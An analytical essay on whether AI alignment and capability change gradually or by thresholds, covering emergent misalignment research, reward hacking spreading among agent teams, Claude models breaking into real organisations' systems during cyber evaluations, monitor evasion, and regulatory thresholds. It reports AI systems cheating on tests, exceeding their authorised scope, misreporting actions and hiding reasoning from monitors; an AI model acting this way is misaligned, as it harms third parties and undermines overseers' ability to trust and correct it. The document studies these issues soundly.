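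The hump shows only near misses, and a paperclip maker might also cause suffering, for instance by running useful simulations of people in pain. A nearly aligned AI might retain enough human feeling to avoid the worst agony. Tomasik has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall. Engineers could also guard against a reversed sign with fairly ordinary checks, and a misguided but well-meaning AI is more plausible and would cause far less suffering. The argument shows that value could fall as alignment rises, but there is no good evidence about how likely that is.

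### Three curves

These positions amount to three different curves relating alignment to value. This table uses invented numbers to show their shapes, where 100 is the value of a fully aligned AI and 0 is the value of a clearly misaligned one.

| Degree of alignment | Gradual | Cliff | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 | −100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
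| Gain from moving from 50% to 90% | +40 | 0 | −90 |

If value rises gradually with alignment, every improvement is worth something, and developers can weigh it against its cost, as carmakers do with brakes. They can release a system, learn from its faults and improve the next one. If alignment has no value below some threshold, an improvement helps only if it eventually leads to a system that crosses it. In that case, people should favour methods that might get there and not build powerful systems until one succeeds, which is roughly MIRI's position.

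The dip is a reason for some people to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes while others aim for the best one. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues for this split on the grounds that avoiding a set of outcomes is easier than hitting one specific target. Designers could, for example, keep an AI's goals far from any that would cause extreme suffering if they went slightly wrong.

Someone unsure which curve is right can average them, weighting each by its probability. With a 60% chance of the gradual curve, 30% of the cliff and 10% of the dip, moving from 50% to 90% alignment gains 15 points on average. If the dip reached −1,000 at 90% alignment, the same move would lose 75 points on average. A small chance of a dip can therefore outweigh the other curves, but only if the dip is very deep.

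Different systems may also have different curves. A chatbot that gives good answers 95% of the time is clearly more useful than one that does so 50% of the time, while an AI that could take over the world might follow the cliff-shaped curve. Experiments on today's models can show whether alignment itself changes smoothly or flips, and how well a model's result on one test predicts the rest of its behaviour, but they can't show what the curves look like for superintelligence.

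### Bad code and a bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a little extra training, known as fine-tuning, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational. The apparent purpose of the insecure code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

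Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

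They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates this activity into about 2.1 million features. Of the ten features that controlled the misalignment most strongly, the strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Bad advice is what a nasty character would give, so training on it strengthens that character, including its other habits.

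Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Adjusting a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

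The amount of change is more a matter of degree, although its breadth makes it look like a switch, since one narrow lesson affects behavior in many unrelated areas. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona was already noticeably more active when 5% was bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Calling those models "not misaligned" would have been correct by that test but would have missed the trend.

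The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Retraining on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. These results are encouraging for efforts to correct partly aligned systems, though Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour was still above its original level after more retraining.

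A model trained to cheat on real coding tasks showed 0% misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A developer using a single pass mark on that test would have classified it as aligned.

### A wrong aim or an unsteady one

The two bookkeepers differ in a way that researchers can measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with several authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, split models' errors into a systematic part and a random part:

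error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 0. One model always answers 3, and another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. If you average nine answers from each, the first model's squared error is still 9, while the second's falls to 1 on average.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. For most tests they collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer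 and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, small purpose-built models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

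Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence, though not very strong, against the view that a misaligned AI would scheme relentlessly. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even when both random and systematic error fall. If total error falls from 20 to 5 and the random part falls from 10 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, while the systematic part falls from 10 to 1.

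The tasks also had clear right answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn it more accurately, and Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would dominate. They see their results as a reason to do more work on badly specified goals.

In these results, incoherence rises gradually with task length. Averaging answers also reduces it gradually, since doubling the number of answers halves the variance. But averaging requires multiple tries, so it can't undo the harm when an agent deletes the wrong database on its first attempt.

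### One accepted cheat

An agent's conduct also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

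Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
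|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% in the top row probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 44% of single agents that saw this sentence cheated, compared with about 6% of team agents that had an empty record and didn't see it.

This is the most switch-like result of the group. For all three models, the first cheat made far more difference than the next two together. But the switch is more sensitive in some models than in others, and this experiment didn't find one in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

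Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. The timing of a warning mattered more. After an honest agent warned the others in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the earlier cheat as accepted, and 82% did if it had.

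The effect lasted better in some settings than in others. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating depended heavily on what was in the agents' context.

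A test of single agents would have rated Luna 93% reliable, which sounds close to aligned. But if 16 such agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would cheat. Once a faulty check accepts that cheat, most of the other agents may cheat too. So a team can be unreliable even when each agent is highly reliable. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary work.

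### Four break-ins

In the summer of 2026 AI developers began to report failures outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and assessed the models' alignment. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly, so it could reach the internet.

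| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Dismissed strong evidence and kept saying it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
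| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Checked, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it called the behaviour misaligned. It judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic had changed its mind about how far to trust the models' own account of what they believed, but with only two labels the revision looks like a complete reversal.

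The models also responded differently when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might cause real damage, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model has the best results in the table, but it continued the attack in most re-runs, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Its problem resembles the random errors that Hägele and colleagues measured, while Mythos 5 seems to have had a more consistent bias. All three models can accurately be called "misaligned", but a developer would need to know which of these problems each one had in order to fix it.

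These are Anthropic's judgements of its own models, and it calls the grades subjective. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers, which casts some doubt on the finding that nothing was hidden. The model's written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems to classify the environment as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident.

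Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If each break-in does limited damage, that improvement prevents more than half of the damage. But if a single break-in would be a disaster, the improvement helps very little for a company that runs such a test ten times, because at 30% a run the chance of at least one break-in is still 97%.

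## Yes-or-no lines in laws and company rules

A developer might know that its model takes a severely harmful action in 30% of simulated runs. It can add safeguards or restrict who gets access, but it must then decide whether to release the model. Laws and company policies have to turn graded evidence into yes-or-no decisions like this one, so most of them include a threshold.

Lines also make obligations predictable. Drivers get steadily more dangerous as they drink, but the law sets one blood alcohol limit, so drivers and police can both tell who has broken it. A company planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars wants to know beforehand which rules will apply. OpenAI and Microsoft got similar certainty when they tied their payments to a date instead of to AGI.

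A line is also harder to argue away if somebody fixed it in advance. When test results come in, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something better. A manager who weighs everything afresh then can usually find a reason to discount alarming results. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a related complaint about companies that set their own risk tolerance through voluntary commitments. He said this "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

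People respond to the line a rule draws as well as to the risk behind it. France applies many labour rules to firms with 50 or more employees, and an unusually large number of French firms have 49. The quantity named in a rule can also become a worse measure of the danger it stood for, and the evidence may be too rough to show which side of the line a case is on. How much each of these problems affects an AI rule depends mostly on what the rule measures.

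### Ten to the power of 25

If a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale across the EU.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9.8 × 10^24 operations and another uses 1.02 × 10^25, about 4% more. The second company must notify the European Commission, test its model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The first has only the duties that apply to every developer of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and summarising the training data. Users probably couldn't tell which model was more capable, and differences in training data quality could easily affect capability more than the extra 4% of computation.

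The Act allows exceptions on both sides of this line. The second company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate the first company's model if it proves just as capable. The line therefore mainly determines whether the company or the Commission has to make the case. A crude measure suits that purpose fairly well, and computing power has the great advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

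The threshold's meaning changes over time, though. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. After three years, a model that would have needed 10^25 operations needs only 1.25 × 10^24. It is just as dangerous, but the presumption no longer covers it. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can also make it more capable, but the threshold doesn't count that computing power because it isn't part of training.

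Growing budgets have the opposite effect. If a middling company starts at 10^24 operations and quadruples its spending on computing power every year, it uses 6.4 × 10^25 after three years, which is well over the line. A threshold meant to cover only a few leading models can end up covering many ordinary ones, while missing small, efficient models that are as capable as the earlier leading models.

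The European Commission can amend the EU's computing threshold. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill set its threshold at 10^26 operations and allowed a different definition if the Secretary of Energy proposed one and Congress approved it, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, the tenfold gap between the EU and Senate thresholds equals about 3.3 years of progress. At that rate, if a legislature took three years to agree on an update, the computing power needed would fall eightfold in the meantime.

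### When nobody can rule it out

A capability threshold is based on something closer to the danger, but nobody can apply it until the model exists, and then someone has to convert test scores into a category. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

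In one test, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had estimated that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 came out on the acceptable side, but Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group. If the true averages were 38% and 50%, the multiple would be 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. These are the extremes, but they show how little one small trial can settle. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, announcing that it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out. It did not apply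 them to Sonnet 4.

Treating doubt as a "yes" works well when a "yes" has mild consequences. ASL-3 meant blocking some answers about weapons and guarding the model's weights more closely, which most customers would hardly notice. But the same policy also committed Anthropic to hold a model back if the company couldn't provide the protections it required. In that case, treating doubt as a "yes" could mean stopping on suspicion while competitors carried on.

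By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out much, and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. All 16 gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, which was no, but their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

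Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company dropped its firm promise to hold models back, separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish regular risk reports. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, links to a redacted report from August in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. A report can describe a risk as a matter of degree, which suits the evidence much better than a yes-or-no verdict does. But it also leaves the company to judge its own case anew each time, which fixed thresholds were meant to prevent.

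OpenAI has kept named categories. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute says its own network test supports that rating. OpenAI has released both models, so the rating seems to trigger safeguards rather than block release. Critical is also the top category, so a model twice as good at hacking would get the same rating.

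### The model that fell short

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One concerned staying within the scope users had authorised, and the other concerned reporting what it had done.

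Overstepping and misreporting are both matters of degree, since a model does each in some share of its tasks. Comparing a new model with the last one is a simple way to turn these rates into a decision, because nobody has to settle how much overstepping is tolerable. The comparison also prevents models from gradually getting worse. Without it, if each of ten successive models overstepped 10% more often than the one before, every release might look acceptable, but the rate would end up 2.6 times as high.

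A new model that behaves exactly as well as the old one has an even chance of scoring worse on any one test through luck, and a 75% chance of scoring worse on at least one of two independent tests. A developer that blocked every such model would reject many good ones, so it has to choose how much worse a score to allow, which is another line. A model can also pass by being only slightly better than a bad predecessor.

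OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the refusal set the company back one product cycle, but it kept its place in the market. That probably made it easier to refuse. It is harder to guess what OpenAI would do if several of its models in a row failed while its rivals' models passed.

### Banning the precursors

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying such a system. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully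 staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department.

This is the same number as in the EU's Act. A European company that lands just above the line by accident has to do more testing and paperwork, while an American company would have to stop work.

The definition of superintelligence had already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the plan on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI put Astra on sale the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes. If Brockman was right, the wording announced that morning might have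 outlawed Astra.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them is banned. They include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this covers models already in use. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic.

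This objection is strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, but "greatly accelerate" reasonably describes either increase. The other traits are just as broad. A model that can bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, and the 2025 trial of Opus 4 might already have counted as help with weapons. As Roll Call and Reason report them, the traits have no thresholds, so each turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no test that current systems could easily pass.

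If the ban does cover today's leading models, it also undermines the rest of the bill, because a company couldn't use a charter to build advanced AI if possessing almost any advanced AI was a crime. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the September summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected models to be kept in a safer form. But Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and Stan gives the maximum sentence as 20 years. Developers who can't tell whether the ban covers their models need a clearer text.

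The idea of covering precursors is still sensible. If nobody can tell exactly where superintelligence begins, a ban on superintelligence alone would apply too late, so the law needs a safety margin before that point. But the bill's margin starts at a point companies have already passed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

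### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei (2026) offered a different design at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation with five elements. Companies would assess the risks of each new leading model, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

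Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he says people often treat "as a binary". At one end of the range, AI companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other end, an AI would build its successor, which would build its own, without any human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, Amodei suggests that developers should have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait considerably. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

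The rule therefore slows a continuous process without having to define when it becomes self-improvement. How much it would slow the process depends on what happens during the wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the delays in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), assuming six more generations of models before the point of no return and no progress during the waits. He calculates the delay only for the 14-day wait, but the same method works for the longer one.

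| Wait after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Six waits with no progress during them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 84 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 12 to 18 months |

The values in the last column are much larger because a real company would keep working with its older models while it waited. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, but they seem closer to what the rule would achieve. Two months is a third of a six-month response cycle.

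Even these figures hold only if the wait applies to every small improvement, and Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose "significantly" meant 20% better by some agreed measure. A company that improved its model by 10% at a time would never have to wait, and after five steps it would have a model 61% better than the first. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, so that the second step triggered the rule, but they would still need the agreed measure.

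### Slopes and edges

Which design is better depends on how bad it is to put the line in the wrong place. Suppose each step up in capability brings a benefit of 1. If harm grows gradually, with the first step doing 0.2 of harm, the second 0.4, and so on, the harm first exceeds the benefit at the sixth step. A regulator who allows that step by mistake causes a net loss of 0.2. Now suppose instead that the steps are harmless until one of them, equally likely to be any from the fifth to the fourteenth, causes a disaster that does 1,000 of harm. The regulator should stop after the fourth step, because allowing a fifth means an average net loss of 99.

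For a continuous risk, a rough line is good enough as long as somebody can adjust it. Amodei's waiting period suits that case. It does little harm if it is unnecessary, and an agency can extend it when failures get worse. Each wait also gives evaluators time to find faults in a model before its developer uses it to build the next. The EU's presumption is similar because it triggers scrutiny that either side can contest.

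A wait doesn't help much at a point of no return, because it only delays the crossing. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down to 50 isn't enough and the driver has to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. For this kind of risk, a better design is a prohibition that applies well before the earliest point where the edge could be, and that nobody can lift just because the latest results look fine. The Sanders and Casar bill takes this form, whatever is wrong with its list of traits.

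Amodei's plan includes one power that could stop a company at a yes-or-no line, the power to block training. But the plan leaves an administrative process to define "unacceptable risk". Lifland supports giving the government that power, and thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would again have the advantage of a number anyone can check.

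Even if one country bans crossing a point of no return, another country could still cross it. The bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He doubts that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, because he thinks this would take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

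The two camps may be closer on what to forbid than on how fast to go. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason says appears only once in the original bill, without a definition. Amodei has offered something close to a definition: an AI that builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He says it would be dangerous for any company to let this happen. Banning it would not affect today's models. But a company could try to stay just inside the law by keeping one engineer to approve each new model, much as a French firm stays at 49 employees. The ban would therefore also have to define how much that engineer must understand.

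## Jumps and trends in measured AI capabilities

A waiting period that applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities requires someone to measure how much more capable each new model is. Such measurements have done less than people hoped to settle the older argument over whether AI progresses in jumps, because the same model can show a large jump on one measure and an ordinary improvement on another.

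### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts measures discontinuities by fitting a curve to past records, such as the longest bridge span, and extending it to see how many years ahead of the trend a new record is. By 2020 the group had done this for nearly forty historical trends and found that large jumps happen, but not often. Ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931 and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much warmer temperatures than earlier superconductors.

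Whether progress looks like a jump depends on what one measures. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but didn't clearly improve explosive power per dollar. Weight mattered more than cost to an air force that had to carry the bomb.

The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on the curve used for the past trend. Suppose a record was 10 in 1900, 20 in 1910 and 40 in 1920, and then suddenly jumps to 160. If the trend is a doubling every decade, the jump is two doublings, or 20 years of progress. If the trend is a straight line at the latest pace of 2 a year, the same jump represents 60 years.

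AI Impacts chose some of its cases because people had suggested them as likely jumps, so its ten events probably overstate how common jumps are. A technology that is a century ahead of a trend that barely moved may also be only a modest improvement. In AI, by contrast, a short lead can be a large improvement. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every three months, a model seven months ahead of trend can do tasks five times as long as the trend predicts.

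### Pass or fail

Suppose a task has ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. An increase of less than a fifth in per-step reliability therefore raises the success rate more than fivefold.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
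|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1.9 steps |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |

The last column works like a time horizon, and it grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% makes the horizon about five times as long.

The sudden rise in the middle column is an artefact if the goal is to measure how the model's underlying skill is changing. But the column should matter to a bank that a thief could rob in ten steps, because a thief who completes only nine gets nothing.

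Much of the early debate about jumps in language models concerned this artefact. In 2022 researchers described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of them. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

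Some jumps in measured capabilities seem to come from the models themselves and not just from how tests are scored. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their error at predicting text falls below a certain value. This remained true when they used continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong marking.

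A 2026 cybersecurity test shows why the distinction still matters. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps to attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. But *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from the following month, points out that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt. If the steps were independent, a model with just over 96% reliability per step would finish 30% of the time, while one with 92% would finish 7% of the time and have about an even chance of failing all ten attempts.

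### Eight curves

Analysts can reduce the artefact by combining many tests into an index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how it built one from several mathematics tests. Each model gets an ability score θ. Each question gets a difficulty b, and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

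If a is 1, a model two points below a question's difficulty answers it correctly 12% of the time, and a model two points above, 88% of the time. Estimating all these numbers together puts models that took different tests on one scale. The scale doesn't stop at 100%, so it can still show progress after models have mastered the easy tests.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: this mathematics index, its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index from a set of programming problems called WeirdML V2.

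| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| A line with at most one bend | A constant rate, or one change of rate at a date the data choose |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Acceleration that gets weaker over time |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
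| Power law | Acceleration whose strength the data determine |
| Exponential | Growth in proportion to what has already accumulated |
| Hyperbola | Growth that becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can fit old data well by matching random noise. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early AI models, checked how well it predicted later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the test. Epoch mainly compared predictions up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached broadly the same conclusions each time.

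Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch found both a jump and a faster trend. To separate their effects, suppose, with invented numbers, that the old trend was 10 points a year, and that the new one starts 5 points higher and rises 25 points a year. At first, the new models are six months ahead of the old trend. A year later they are two years ahead, and three-quarters of that gap comes from the faster trend.

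The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for describing it with two lines. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The acceleration may also not extend to all capabilities, because all three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is weak evidence against a general speed-up, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

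### A ruler that keeps running out

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known trend in AI, and its doubling time depends on the period and tasks used to estimate it. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
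|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | × 17 |

The models were the same in both middle columns, but the tasks had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The top row is the same in both columns because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The difference between rows matters more for planning, because the rate in the bottom row allows less than half as many response cycles as the rate in the top row.

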